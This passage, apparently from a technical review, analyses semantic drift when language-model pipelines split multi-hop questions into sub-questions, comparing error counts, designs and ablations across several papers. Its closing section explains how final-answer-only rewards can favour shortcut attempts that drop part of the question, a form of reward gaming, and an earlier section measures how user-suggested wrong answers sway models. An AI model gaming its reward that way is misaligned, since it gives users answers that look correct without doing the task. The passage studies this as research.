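Disagreement is a useful signal on Bamboogle, but on MuSiQue its F1 is barely higher than flagging everything would get. F1 is even more misleading for weak models. Llama 3.1 8B got 91% of MuSiQue wrong, so a system that refused every question would match the method's F1 of 0.95. AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, is a fairer measure. With GPT-5.1, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.81 on Bamboogle and 0.72 on MuSiQue.

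In 17 of the 18 comparisons that Madhwal and colleagues highlight, disagreement had a higher F1 than asking the model whether it was sure. But the whole-plan version of disagreement needs four model calls and 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer, while asking "Are you sure?" needs two calls and 1.3 times as many tokens.

The method misses errors that appear in both answers. On Mintaka, it missed about two-thirds of GPT-5.1's wrong answers. On CRAG, another of the six datasets, asking the model whether it was sure gave an F1 of 0.66, against 0.53 for the method. Flagging an answer if either approach flagged it raised F1 to 0.75.

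Disagreement also doesn't show which answer to trust. Madhwal and colleagues report that both answers were wrong in about 67% of disagreements for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this doesn't fit their other figures. On Mintaka, GPT-5.1's answers disagreed on about 19 questions, and the direct answer was wrong on 13 and right on 6. The whole plan produced two more correct answers than the direct approach, so it must have been right on about 8 of the 13. That leaves both answers wrong in 5 of the 19 disagreements (26%), not the 68% reported in the paper. The published percentages fit much better if they cover every question that either approach got wrong, including those where both gave the same wrong answer.

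A similar calculation over all six datasets gives a share of about 40% for GPT-5.1. The other disagreements split almost evenly between cases where only the direct answer was right and cases where only the decomposed answer was, so always switching to the decomposed answer would barely improve accuracy.

When the plan has been verified, a disagreement between the direct answer and the answer reached through sub-questions suggests a problem in knowledge or execution. When the model writes the sub-questions itself, drift is another possible cause, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which cause is responsible. The question may also be ambiguous. Madhwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for the area of the most populous city in Punjab. It answered 159 km² directly and 1,772 km² through the sub-questions, where it had chosen Lahore. The reference answer was 310 km². They class this as a gap in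 knowledge, but Punjab is both a state in India and a province in Pakistan, and Lahore is a reasonable choice for the province.

Drift can also occur without any disagreement. The sub-question about the capital of Nepal still leads to the right answer, and a model that confuses two roles in a sub-question may also confuse them when it answers directly.

To find out whether drift caused a disagreement, a reviewer has to check the sub-answers. If they are all correct and the system combined them as planned, but the final answer is wrong, the decomposition is unfaithful. If a sub-answer is wrong, the reviewer can correct it and rerun the later steps. If the final answer is still wrong once every sub-answer is correct, the likely cause is the sub-questions or the rule for combining them.

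## How much drift reaches the final answer

Even rare drift adds up over a chain of sub-questions. Suppose each sub-question keeps its intended meaning with probability f, and the solver answers a sound sub-question correctly with probability a. If every step has to succeed and the steps are independent, a chain of n steps gives the right answer with probability

(fa)ⁿ

With f = 0.95, a = 0.9 and n = 4, the chain succeeds with probability 0.855⁴, or 53.4%. Without drift, the probability would be 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. Some systems can catch and repair a drifted sub-question. If the probability of repair is r, a step ends up with the right meaning with probability f + (1 − f)r. For r = 0.7, that is 0.985, and the four-step chain succeeds 61.8% of the time.

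| Steps | No drift | 5% of steps drift | 5% drift, 70% of those repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.0% | 73.1% | 78.6% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 62.5% | 69.7% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 53.4% | 61.8% |
| 8 | 43.0% | 28.6% | 38.1% |

The repair step can also damage sound sub-questions. This example has nineteen sound sub-questions for every drifted one, so the benefit disappears if the step damages more than 3.7% of the sound ones.

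The accuracy lost to drift also depends on the solver. Without repairs, drift in a four-step chain removes 18.5% of the answers that would have been correct. This lowers accuracy by 4.5 percentage points for a solver that gets 70% of sound sub-questions right, and by 17.8 points for one that gets 99% right. Drift therefore lowers accuracy more as solvers improve, unless decomposers improve as well.

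### Where independence fails

The formula uses the same f for chains of every length, which is probably wrong. *GRASP* (Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu, 2026) describes a system that plans a list of sub-questions and gives each one to a separate agent. In a test on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, its plans had the same number of steps as the reference for 89.4% of two-step questions, 78.5% of three-step questions and 66.9% of four-step questions. If each step had the same independent chance of being right, the two-step figure would imply about 80% for four steps. A matching step count is only a rough sign of a faithful plan, but Ling and colleagues' frame shift rates also rise with chain length. If f fell to 0.85 in four-step chains, the formula would give 34% instead of 53%.

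Drift may also cluster, because an ambiguous question can cause several of its sub-questions to drift. If 5% of sub-questions drift independently, 18.5% of four-step chains contain at least one that drifted. If the drifted sub-questions instead fill entire chains, only 5% of chains are affected, and the system gets about 62% of its answers right. Two systems with the same drift rate per step can therefore differ by 9 points in accuracy.

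The formula also assumes that one drifted step always ruins the answer, but a drifted question such as "What is the capital of Nepal?" can still lead to the right answer, Kathmandu. In Jenkins and colleagues' test, plans with the wrong number of steps led to the right answer 43.3% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the other plans. Part of that gap exists because long questions are harder and more often get the wrong number of steps. Among questions of the same length, the gap averages about 6 percentage points, which could be due to chance because only 178 plans had the wrong number of steps.

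### Do early errors lock in?

Jenkins and colleagues warn that early errors persist in a system like theirs. An agent can reword its own search for at most two rounds, but once it commits to an answer, no later step can revise it. If that answer is wrong, the later agents build on it and use their full budget on a chain that can no longer succeed. Jenkins and colleagues are describing the design here and do not measure how often this happens.

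They also argue that decomposition errors cascade in self-ask when it runs one search per sub-question. They report that this method did worse on MuSiQue than a single search with the original question, but their figures show this only for F1, which fell from 46.6% to 43.8%. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 26.6% to 33.2%.

*DTKG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence for lock-in. It describes a system that follows links in a database of entities and their relations. In 15 of the 100 wrong answers examined, a wrong entity at the first step had broken the whole chain. For instance, a system asked for the spouse of the director of *Inception* might start from the film's cinematographer, and every later step would then be about the wrong person. These errors start with a bad lookup, though, so the decomposer may have written a good first sub-question.

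Kim and colleagues take the opposite view, based on Hi-Q, the system with the coverage verifier. They argue that a bad split usually produces a sub-question that the retrieved text can't answer, so Hi-Q returns "unresolved" instead of a wrong answer.

Their main evidence is the test in which they took a majority vote over several first splits of each MuSiQue question.

| First splits | Exactly correct | Cost |
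|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.4% | 1.0× |
| 2 | 38.3% | 1.8× |
| 3 | 39.0% | 2.6× |

They take the small gain from voting as a sign that early errors rarely survive, but it might have been small even if they often did. Suppose 15% of first splits ruin the answer, independently of one another. With three splits, at least two would fail in 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³, or about 6% of cases, so voting would lower the failure rate by about 9 points. Hi-Q splits only about half of MuSiQue's questions, and those are the harder half. On a cleaned subset of 279 questions that it could not answer at first, it eventually got 38.7% right. If a sound split leads to a correct answer 40% of the time, voting would raise overall accuracy by 0.5 × 0.09 × 0.4, or about 1.8 points, which is close to the observed gain of 1.6.

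The test is therefore consistent with a lot of lock-in or with very little, because voting can correct a solver's mistakes too, which may account for some of the 1.6 points. The alternative splits may also have been worse than the first, since each had to use a different bridge fact.

### Drift that has an answer

The case for absorption depends on drifted sub-questions having no answer in the retrieved text. Kim and colleagues altered the conditions in 50 queries so that the text no longer answered them, and Hi-Q declined to answer 49. This is a good result for unanswerable queries. But a drifted sub-question such as "Who was the chief structural engineer of the Burj Khalifa?" has an answer, and a system that finds it has no basis for returning "unresolved".

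The repair probability r can be broken down to allow for this. Let u be the share of drifted sub-questions that the text can't answer, d the chance that the system declines to answer one of those, and s the chance that it then repairs the plan. Then

r = u × d × s

With d = 0.98, from Kim and colleagues' test, and an assumed s of 0.7, the system in the four-step example gets 61% of its answers right if 90% of drifted sub-questions are unanswerable. If only 20% are unanswerable, it gets 55% right, barely better than the 53% it would get without repairs.

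Both sides could then be right about different kinds of drift. A sub-question with an impossible added condition, such as a request for the 44th US president from Ohio, is likely to return "unresolved". A changed role or a reversed relation often leads to a real person with a real birthplace, so the error stays in the chain. None of these studies measured u. Measuring it would do more to settle the dispute than another voting test.

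### What the error counts include

Several teams have read failed answers and sorted them by cause. Their figures for bad decompositions range from 8% to 33%, but they did not all count the same thing.

*PRISM*'s 8% comes from a manual inspection of 100 failures on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Jenkins and colleagues read 50 wrong answers on MuSiQue and attributed 13 to the plan. In another 23, an agent had enough evidence but reached the wrong conclusion. Retrieval caused 8 errors, and the remaining 6 came from flaws in the dataset, such as a question that confused Atlanta in Georgia with Atlanta in Michigan. *PRoH* (2025), whose system also plans its sub-questions, attributes 33% of errors to planning and 43% to writing the final answer.

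The largest of these counts, in *DetouR* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), does not include drift. It covers four search agents, each run on 1,500 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1,500 from HotpotQA, for a total of 6,000 runs per dataset. The paper sorts the wrong answers by where the evidence was lost. In a reading error, the model that wrote the final answer had all the necessary pages but still got it wrong.

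| Source | Cases examined | Bad plans or sub-questions | Largest reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PRISM* | 100 failures on HotpotQA and MuSiQue | 8% | No full breakdown |
| Jenkins and colleagues | 50 wrong answers on MuSiQue | 26% | Wrong conclusion from adequate evidence, 46% |
| *PRoH* | Errors, by part of the system | 33% | Final answer, 43% |
| Kim and colleagues | 100 "unresolved" results on MuSiQue | 10% | Query too broad for the search, 66% |
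| Wang and colleagues (DTKG) | 100 wrong answers on six datasets | 14% needed a mixed type of plan | Insufficient information, 57% |
| Chen and colleagues (DetouR) | Wrong answers from 6,000 runs per dataset | No category | Reading errors, 55% and 57% |

Hi-Q correctly answered some of the questions in Kim and colleagues' 10%, so that figure is not a share of wrong answers. The sample also excludes any drifted sub-question that Hi-Q answered. Of the other cases in the sample, 14 involved defective evidence in the dataset, and in 10 the text supported an answer that Hi-Q failed to give.

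Chen and colleagues' scheme doesn't separate drift from other causes of missing pages. One of their questions is where Nancy Lincoln's husband was buried. The first search returned her page, which links to her husband, Thomas Lincoln, but the agent then searched for Joseph Hanks instead. If it never retrieved Thomas Lincoln's page, the scheme would record a missing page, even though the search engine had done what the agent asked. Missing pages account for about 44% of the wrong answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 41% on HotpotQA, and drift could have caused any share of them.

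The high rate of reading errors in that study also reflects a weak reader, a model with 7 billion parameters. Even with only the necessary pages, it answered 48.8% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 57.3% of HotpotQA questions exactly right.

Other studies also found that retrieving the right text is often not enough. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, examined individual steps on three datasets and found that in nearly half of the failed steps, the system had retrieved the right passage but couldn't extract the fact. In *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026), the retrieved text contained the answer to 77.2% of MuSiQue questions, but a model with 8 billion parameters answered only 23.6% correctly. The paper classes the difference as reasoning failure. That category can also include drift, because a text that mentions both the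 architect and the engineer still contains the right answer when the system asks about the wrong one.

*PRISM* gives a figure of about 53% for MuSiQue but describes it as two different quantities. In one place, it is the share of wrong answers for which the system had all the evidence. In another, it is the share of questions the system got wrong among those for which it had all the evidence. A reader can't tell which one the figure measures.

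### Why the counts differ

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between *PRISM*'s 8% and Jenkins and colleagues' 26%. The 95% confidence intervals, about 4% to 15% and 16% to 40%, do not overlap.

The design of the two systems probably explains much of the difference. PRISM uses its sub-questions only to choose passages from a small set, 10 per question for HotpotQA and 20 for MuSiQue. The agents that choose the passages also see the original question, and the model that writes the final answer works from that question and the chosen passages. A drifted sub-question can therefore do harm only by leading the system to choose the wrong passages. In Jenkins and colleagues' system, each sub-answer goes into the next step, so a bad sub-question can affect the final answer more directly. Their agents also see the original question, but they can't change an earlier answer.

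The number of steps in a question also matters. Almost all of the 13 planning errors that Jenkins and colleagues found were on questions with three or four steps. *PRISM*'s sample included HotpotQA, whose questions mostly need two steps.

The strength of the solver changes the percentages even when the decomposer stays the same. Suppose a reviewer assigns each wrong answer to the first mistake in the chain. Under the simple model without repairs, the share assigned to drift is

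(1 − f) / (1 − fa)

With f = 0.95, decomposition errors make up 15% of all errors for a solver that answers 70% of sound sub-questions correctly, 34% for one that answers 90% correctly, and 72% for one that answers 98% correctly. A small share of decomposition errors may therefore only mean that the solver makes many mistakes of its own.

Strong models can also make drift harder to see. When Kim and colleagues tried GPT-5 in Hi-Q, its sub-questions often included bridge entities that the system had never retrieved. If the model recalls the right name, the answer is correct and the drift isn't counted as an error. The sub-question is still unfaithful, like one about Chicago written before the system has looked up the architect's birthplace.

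Reviewers also need a rule for answers with more than one mistake. In the four-step example with 5% drift and a solver that is right 90% of the time, 46.6% of answers are wrong. About 40% of those wrong answers involve a drifted sub-question, and drift is the first mistake in 34%. But removing all drift would correct only 26%, because the solver would still get the others wrong. A team could report any of these three figures as the share of errors due to drift.

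The boundary between planning and answering is uncertain too. One recurring cause of the 23 wrong conclusions in Jenkins and colleagues' sample was that an agent misread its sub-question and extracted a nearby fact, even though the plan was sound. A reviewer who counted every change of meaning as drift would add these cases to the 13 planning errors.

### Measuring the effect directly

Comparing drift rates with accuracy avoids some of these problems. On MuSiQue, Ling and colleagues changed how the system stored information and controlled its steps while keeping the planner and search method the same.

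| Set-up | Exactly correct | Frame shift | Anchor shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain plan with text notes | 31.3% | 17.1% | 20.2% |
| Structured record of entities and constraints | 43.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| Ability to go back and repair | 39.2% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Both | 48.5% | 12.1% | 8.8% |

The structured record raised accuracy by 12 points and reduced frame shift by 1.5 points. The ability to go back raised accuracy by only 8 points, though it reduced frame shift by 4. Less frame shift therefore can't account for most of the improvement. Accuracy followed anchor shift more closely, but the anchor shift rate mainly measures whether the search found text about the right entity.

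A cleaner experiment would introduce drift deliberately, by taking 200 questions that a system answers correctly from verified plans and changing one condition in one sub-question of each. In half of them, the altered sub-question should still have an answer, as when "engineer" replaces "architect", and in the other half it should have none. The share of final answers that stay correct in each half would show how often the system recovers from that kind of drift. Running the unaltered plans a second time would show how many answers change by chance.

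## Designing a pipeline that stays on the question

A checker finds drift after the decomposer has written the sub-questions, but a good design can prevent some of it. Every sub-question can change the meaning of the original question, so the first design choice is whether to decompose the question at all.

### Whether to split

Hi-Q, the system with the coverage verifier, first searches with the question as written. It passes the top five passages to a reader model, which either answers from them or reports that they contain no answer. If the reader answers, Hi-Q stops. Otherwise, it splits the question into two parts and repeats the process on each, with at most four levels of splitting.

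Kim and colleagues justify this policy with a rule about costs. Let p be the probability that the retrieved passages don't support an answer. If they do support one, splitting is needless and has a cost Δ_R, which includes extra model calls and the risk of drift. If they don't, stopping has a cost Δ_U, mostly a wrong or missing answer. The expected cost of splitting is (1 − p)Δ_R and the expected cost of stopping is pΔ_U, so the system should split when

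p ≥ Δ_R / (Δ_R + Δ_U)

If stopping too early is as bad as a needless split, the system should split once p reaches 50%. If stopping too early is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 10%.

Two Hi-Q results allow a rough estimate of how likely a question must be to need splitting before splitting it improves expected accuracy. On 300 questions, 100 from each of three datasets, Hi-Q got 60.7% exactly right when it split only after the reader failed and 57.3% when it always split. In a separate comparison on 3,000 questions, a system that never split scored 9.7 points lower than Hi-Q. Always splitting mainly hurts the roughly 65% of questions that don't need it, and never splitting hurts the other 35%. Dividing each loss by the share of questions affected gives about 5 points for a needless split and 28 for a missing one, which puts the threshold near 16%. Accounting for speed and token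 use as well as accuracy would raise it.

The 3.4-point advantage over always splitting amounts to ten questions, and Kim and colleagues give no confidence interval. If the selective policy corrected 20 answers and made 10 correct ones wrong, for example, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.10. The advantage did appear in all three datasets, and it fits Madhwal and colleagues' finding that even verified decompositions barely help the strongest models. But nobody counted the drifted sub-questions in the two conditions, so drift is only one possible reason the extra splits did harm.

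Hi-Q splits a query whenever the reader finds no answer, without calculating p. The reader found none for 11 of 100 answerable queries. To see whether a better estimate would help, Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on 3,060 decisions whose outcomes they knew and used it to decide whether to make the first split. At one threshold, accuracy fell by 0.3 points and the average number of model calls rose from 7.6 to 10.4. At the other, accuracy fell by 1.4 points and calls rose to 8.6. Neither change in accuracy was statistically significant, but the classifier brought no improvement over splitting whenever the reader failed to answer.

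A classifier that sees only the question does worse, because whether a question needs splitting depends on the documents. If a biography of Adrian Smith gives both his birthplace and its population, the Burj Khalifa question needs no split. Kim and colleagues trained an existing router, Adaptive-RAG, to choose a search strategy from the question alone. It chose several rounds of search for 959 of 1,000 MuSiQue questions and got 26.4% right, compared with 27.3% from using several rounds every time.

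Another weakness is that the reader can signal only "answered" or "not answered", with no option for passages that support only part of the question. If the reader answers from a passage that meets three of the four conditions, Hi-Q stops without searching for support for the fourth. A builder can reduce this risk by listing the conditions and asking the reader to quote support for each one.

### Splitting only for the search

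Much of the benefit of splitting a question comes from better search results. Kim and colleagues looked at 279 MuSiQue questions that Hi-Q could not answer at first. Searching with the full question had found every necessary passage for 7.9% of them, while searching with the sub-questions did so for 42.7%, even when the total stayed at five passages.

A system can get this benefit and still work from the original question. *Question's Gambit* (Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a module that runs once, before a search agent starts work. The agent's model lists the clues in the question, such as a date, a place or a partial description. The module searches for each clue separately but includes the full question in every search. It then merges the results, and another model ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole question. The agent receives the best documents and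 then works as usual.

BrowseComp-Plus is a set of 830 difficult questions with a collection of about 100,000 documents. The module raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on it from 83.1% to 90.5%, or by about 61 questions. The module also expands the wording of each clue and reorders the documents, so splitting the question may account for only part of the gain.

This design limits the damage from drift. If the module misreads a clue, it wastes a search, but no later step treats the result as fact. The design suits questions in which many conditions describe one person or thing. In a chain, some searches depend on names that the question doesn't contain. No clue in the Burj Khalifa question mentions Chicago, so the agent would still have to find that name and search again.

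### Planning at once or step by step

If the system does need sub-questions, the decomposer can write them all in advance or as the answers arrive. Hi-Q splits the question as it goes, and Kim and colleagues compared it with two simpler versions. One split the question only once, at the start. The other ignored the dependencies between parts, so it could search for the architect's birthplace before identifying the architect.

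| Version | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Q | 64.3% | 45.0% | 64.5% | 57.9% |
| One fixed split | 58.0% | 39.0% | 57.6% | 51.5% |
| Dependencies ignored | 62.5% | 34.2% | 44.5% | 47.1% |

Ignoring dependencies did the most harm, lowering the score on 2WikiMultiHopQA by 20 points. The score on HotpotQA fell by less than 2 points, probably because Hi-Q splits only 10.7% of those questions.

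That low share makes the 6.3-point loss from a fixed split on HotpotQA hard to explain. If the fixed version had split only the same 10.7% of questions, it would have had to answer about 59% of them wrongly where Hi-Q answered correctly. More likely, it also split questions that Hi-Q answered directly. The comparison would then combine the effects of when to split and whether to split at all, and planning in advance could account for much less than the average loss of 6.4 points.

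In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite. They claim that an agent without a plan writes each query in reaction to the last documents it read, and gradually drifts away from the question. Their example is "For which club did the winner of the 2007 Ballon d'Or play in 2012?" The Ballon d'Or is an annual award for the best footballer. An agent without a plan asked for both the 2007 winner and the 2012 club in its first query. The search returned pages about the 2011 and 2012 awards, and the agent answered "Lionel Messi".

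The paper's own agent, PL-Search, first wrote a two-step plan that kept the two years separate: identify the 2007 winner, then find that player's club in 2012. Its first search found Kaká, and its second found Real Madrid, the correct answer. A simple type check would also have caught the other agent's mistake, because the answer had to be a club and Messi is a player.

Qian and colleagues compared PL-Search with AutoRefine, a similar agent that doesn't write a plan, using 12 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. PL-Search did better on multi-hop questions with every model, by 5.3 points on average. AutoRefine had failed to train properly with one of the models, and the average gain without that model is 4.1 points. The two agents were also trained differently, so the plan may not be responsible for the whole gain.

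Searches may not follow the plan. In another of their examples, the question is who designed the ship used by the leader of the first team to cross the interior of Greenland. The plan's second step is to find the ship that this leader, Fridtjof Nansen, used. But the agent searched for the ship he used "during his first crossing of the Greenland interior", a condition that is in neither the plan nor the question. Nansen crossed Greenland in 1888, but the ship in the reference answer, the *Fram*, is from his 1893 expedition. The search returned the *Fram* anyway. A more literal search engine might have found the vessel that took him to Greenland. A drift check has to cover the search queries as well as the plan.

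### Small models and unfinished sub-questions

Planning might matter most for small models. Ji, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Friendly Dynamic Enhancement Chain for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, state that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters are prone to semantic drift when they write sub-questions one at a time from long contexts. They cite earlier work for this and don't measure drift in that setting themselves.

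Their system, DEC, writes the whole list first. Before each search, a model rewrites the next sub-question using the answers so far, so "When was him born?" becomes "When was Craig Newmark born?" A small extra model then picks out keywords to help choose documents. They compared DEC with self-ask, which writes its sub-questions one by one, on 500 questions from each dataset. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B, counting an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer:

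| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ask | 35.2% | 44.6% | 13.2% |
| Self-ask with DEC's keyword search | 43.4% | 47.3% | 15.1% |
| DEC | 47.2% | 49.2% | 17.2% |
| DEC without the advance plan | 44.4% | 35.7% | 12.2% |
| DEC without rewriting | 36.5% | 27.8% | 8.7% |
| DEC without either | 39.0% | 26.8% | 8.6% |

When self-ask uses the same keyword search as DEC, DEC leads by only 2 to 4 points. The results also don't support the idea that writing sub-questions one by one mainly hurts small models. DEC beat ordinary self-ask by 5.1, 6.5 and 7.7 points on the three datasets with GPT-4o, and by 12.0, 4.6 and 4.0 points with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. If small models were hurt most, Llama should have gained more than GPT-4o on all three datasets, but it did so only on HotpotQA.

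There is some evidence that small models drift more when they write the full list in advance. Ji and colleagues found that 84% to 89% of the content words in DEC's sub-questions came from the original question with Llama, compared with 91% to 95% with GPT-4o. Llama therefore added more words of its own, though some may have been harmless, like "born" in place of "birthplace".

Rewriting has the larger effect in the table. Without it, DEC did about as badly as it did with neither a plan nor rewriting, and it did worse on HotpotQA. A list of sub-questions helps little if the system sends "When was him born?" to a search engine. Similarly, Hi-Q did much worse when it ignored dependencies.

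These results favor a combined design. The decomposer writes a plan with placeholders before the first search, which keeps a record of what was asked. The system then fills in each sub-question just before using it and changes the plan only when a step fails. Hi-Q's results also suggest that the system should split a question only as far as the search requires. When Kim and colleagues allowed only one level of splitting and shortened the model's written reasoning, average accuracy fell from 57.9% to 54.6%, while model calls fell from 5.7 to 2.9.

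The system also has to combine the answers to its sub-questions. Kim and colleagues built 400 questions with two to five parts and gave two versions of a system the correct plan for each. Both versions searched and read the same way, but one combined the answers two at a time and got 98.5% of the questions right, while the other combined them all in a single step and got 71.0%. The questions were artificial, so the gap may be smaller in practice, but it suggests that a system can still fail at the last step when it has to combine many correct sub-answers at once.

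### What the solver sees

A pipeline can show the solver only the current sub-question, or the original question as well. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested the first option, which they called factored decomposition, at Anthropic with a model from the Claude 1.3 generation.

The model first writes a list of sub-questions, some of which refer to the answers of others. Once the answers a sub-question refers to are available, the model answers it in a new conversation, without the original question or the other steps. Then it updates the list, filling in answers and removing or editing the remaining sub-questions, and repeats the process until it signals that it has enough information. Finally, it receives the original question again, with all the sub-questions and answers, and chooses an answer.

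They compared this with two methods that keep everything in one conversation. One was ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and the other had the model write and answer sub-questions as it went. The tests used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets.

| Measure | Step-by-step reasoning | Sub-questions in one conversation | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
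| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The last two rows measure the other kind of faithfulness, whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. For the second row, Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted a mistake into one step, had the model redo the later steps, and checked whether the final answer changed. A model that ignores its own reasoning would usually give the same answer. For the third row, they added a sentence in which the user says a particular wrong option is probably correct. Factored decomposition lost much less accuracy than the other methods. Answering sub-questions in one conversation lost the most, so the smaller loss seems to come from separating the steps and not from the question-and-answer format.

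The same separation can hide drift. Suppose a user asks the Burj Khalifa question and adds, "I think the architect was William Baker." If the decomposer writes "Who is the architect of the Burj Khalifa?", an isolated solver never sees the suggestion and can answer "Adrian Smith". But if the decomposer accepts the suggestion and writes "Where was William Baker born?", the isolated solver can't tell that the sub-question is about the wrong person. A solver given the original question could notice that Baker was an engineer, though it would also see the user's mistaken suggestion.

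The second row of the table has a similar drawback. A final answer that follows the steps closely helps readers inspect the reasoning, but it will also follow a drifted step. In a third of cases, a mistake in one step changed the final answer, even though the model saw the original question again at the end.

Isolation also made some sub-questions impossible to answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without their context. When it got no answer, it sometimes asked much the same thing again instead of adding the missing detail.

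The cost of isolation persists in newer models. As Madhwal and colleagues found, GPT-5.1 loses accuracy when it sees each verified step alone. Later systems mostly show the original question to some parts of the pipeline and not to others:

- In DEC, the model that rewrites sub-questions sees the original question, but the solver sees only the rewritten sub-question and the documents.
- Hi-Q shows its solver the original question, with an instruction to use it only for interpreting the sub-question. If a sub-question has several valid answers, the solver must return all of them.
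- THOR, the system with the structured memory, also shows its solver the original question. The model that checks the solver's answers sees the sub-question, the answer and the evidence, but not the original.

The ablations of these systems don't isolate this choice, so they can't show which arrangement is best. THOR's arrangement has a clear gap because its checker can confirm that William Baker was the structural engineer but can't detect that the user asked about the architect. The original question is more useful to a checker than to a solver, since the checker's job is to compare the sub-question with it.

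A reasonable compromise is to give the solver the user's question without the user's opinions about the answer. The solver's input would then show that the question is about an architect, but not that the user suspects Baker. None of these papers has tested this, and the step that removes the opinions could also remove a condition from the question by mistake.

### Typed slots and replanning

A long plan is easier to follow if the system stores it as a form instead of free text. THOR's memory has a slot for each step, containing the sub-question, the main entity and the expected type of answer. For the question "Which university did the author of *The Hobbit* attend?", the first answer must be a person and the second a university. A film title in the first slot would fail the type check.

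After each attempt, THOR checks the entity, the answer type and the supporting text. A controller uses the results to choose one of four actions:

1. If every check passes, it stores the answer and continues to the next step.
2. If the text doesn't mention the main entity, it searches again.
3. If another check fails, it rewrites the current step and leaves the earlier ones alone.
4. If the step keeps failing after three retries, it replans, and may change earlier steps too.

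In Ling and colleagues' published algorithm, the rule for a missing entity comes before the rule that limits retries. A pipeline that followed this order literally would keep searching for an entity that appears nowhere in the documents and never reach replanning. Anyone who copies the design should put the retry rule first.

In the controlled test on MuSiQue, the structured record of typed slots raised accuracy more than the controller, which goes back and makes repairs. Together they added 17.2 points, a little less than the sum of their separate gains, so they probably fix some of the same errors. A builder with time for only one should start with the slots, which also need no extra model calls for retries.

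More retries aren't always better. Ling and colleagues tried three limits on MuSiQue:

| Retries allowed per step | Exactly correct | Frame shift | Anchor shift | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.2% | 16.4% | 10.1% | 6,683 |
| 3 | 48.5% | 12.1% | 8.8% | 9,872 |
| 5 | 46.2% | 13.7% | 9.1% | 13,231 |

The paper reports that accuracy rises consistently with the retry limit, but its own figures show accuracy falling between three and five retries. The drop is small and may be due to chance. It may also occur because each retry can rewrite a step, which gives the system another chance to drift.

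These tests used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. Ling and colleagues also tested THOR on newer models, comparing each with the same model on its own. On MuSiQue, THOR raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 24.5% to 56.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 38.3% to 45.1%, but lowered that of OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, from 41.7% to 39.1%. The gain is therefore worth measuring again on a current model before adding the extra calls.

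Types catch only some kinds of drift. The type "person" fits William Baker, the structural engineer of the Burj Khalifa, as well as Adrian Smith, its architect. The slot should therefore also hold the exact words of the condition, such as "architect of the Burj Khalifa", copied from the user's question, so that the checker can compare the answer with the role as well as the type.

### One question through the whole pipeline

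The following invented run combines these parts. The user asks, "What is the population of the birthplace of the Burj Khalifa's architect?"

1. **Direct attempt.** The system searches with the whole question. The passages describe the tower but give no birthplace or population, so the reader finds no answer and the system decides to split.
2. **Conditions.** A model copies the conditions from the question: the building is the Burj Khalifa, the person is its architect, the place is that person's birthplace, and the answer is a population.
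3. **First split.** The decomposer writes "Who was the engineer of the Burj Khalifa?" and "What is the population of #1's birthplace?" The coverage verifier recombines them, notices that "engineer" has replaced "architect", and corrects the first part.
4. **First answer.** The search returns a page about the tower's structure, and the solver answers "William Baker". He is a person and the page mentions the Burj Khalifa, so two checks pass. The third fails because the page calls him an engineer. The controller rewrites the step to ask for the architect who designed the building, and the solver answers "Adrian Smith".
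5. **Second split.** A search for the population of Adrian Smith's birthplace finds nothing useful. The decomposer divides this part into "Where was Adrian Smith born?" and "What is the population of #2?", and the verifier accepts the split.
6. **Birthplace.** The guitarist of Iron Maiden is also called Adrian Smith, and he was born in London. The model that writes the query can see the original question, so it adds "architect" to the name. The solver answers "Chicago".
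7. **Population.** The system fills in the last placeholder, searches for the population of Chicago and finds about 2.7 million. The answer is a number, as the slot requires.
8. **Final check.** A model compares the completed chain with the user's question and the list of conditions. All four conditions are met, and the system answers "about 2.7 million".

If the verifier had missed the word "engineer" in the third stage, the checks in the fourth could all have passed, because the page does support Baker as the engineer. The system would then have gone on to Fulton, Missouri, and its population of 12,000. Only the final check could still have caught the error, so it needs the user's own words as well as the plan.

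The run takes about 19 model calls if each job needs one. Hi-Q averages 5.7 calls per question and THOR averages 9.8. A question that the reader can answer from the first search needs only one call.

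## Training a decomposer without rewarding drift

Training can teach a decomposer to preserve a question's meaning or to change it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Search agents often learn from a reward that depends only on the final answer, such as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

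A reward based only on the final answer discourages drift only when the drift leads to a wrong answer. Suppose one attempt at the Burj Khalifa question goes through all three steps, while another asks only "What is the population of Chicago?" Both earn the same reward. The short attempt also gives the solver fewer chances to make a mistake, so attempts like it may earn more over many questions.

### Higher accuracy from worse sub-questions

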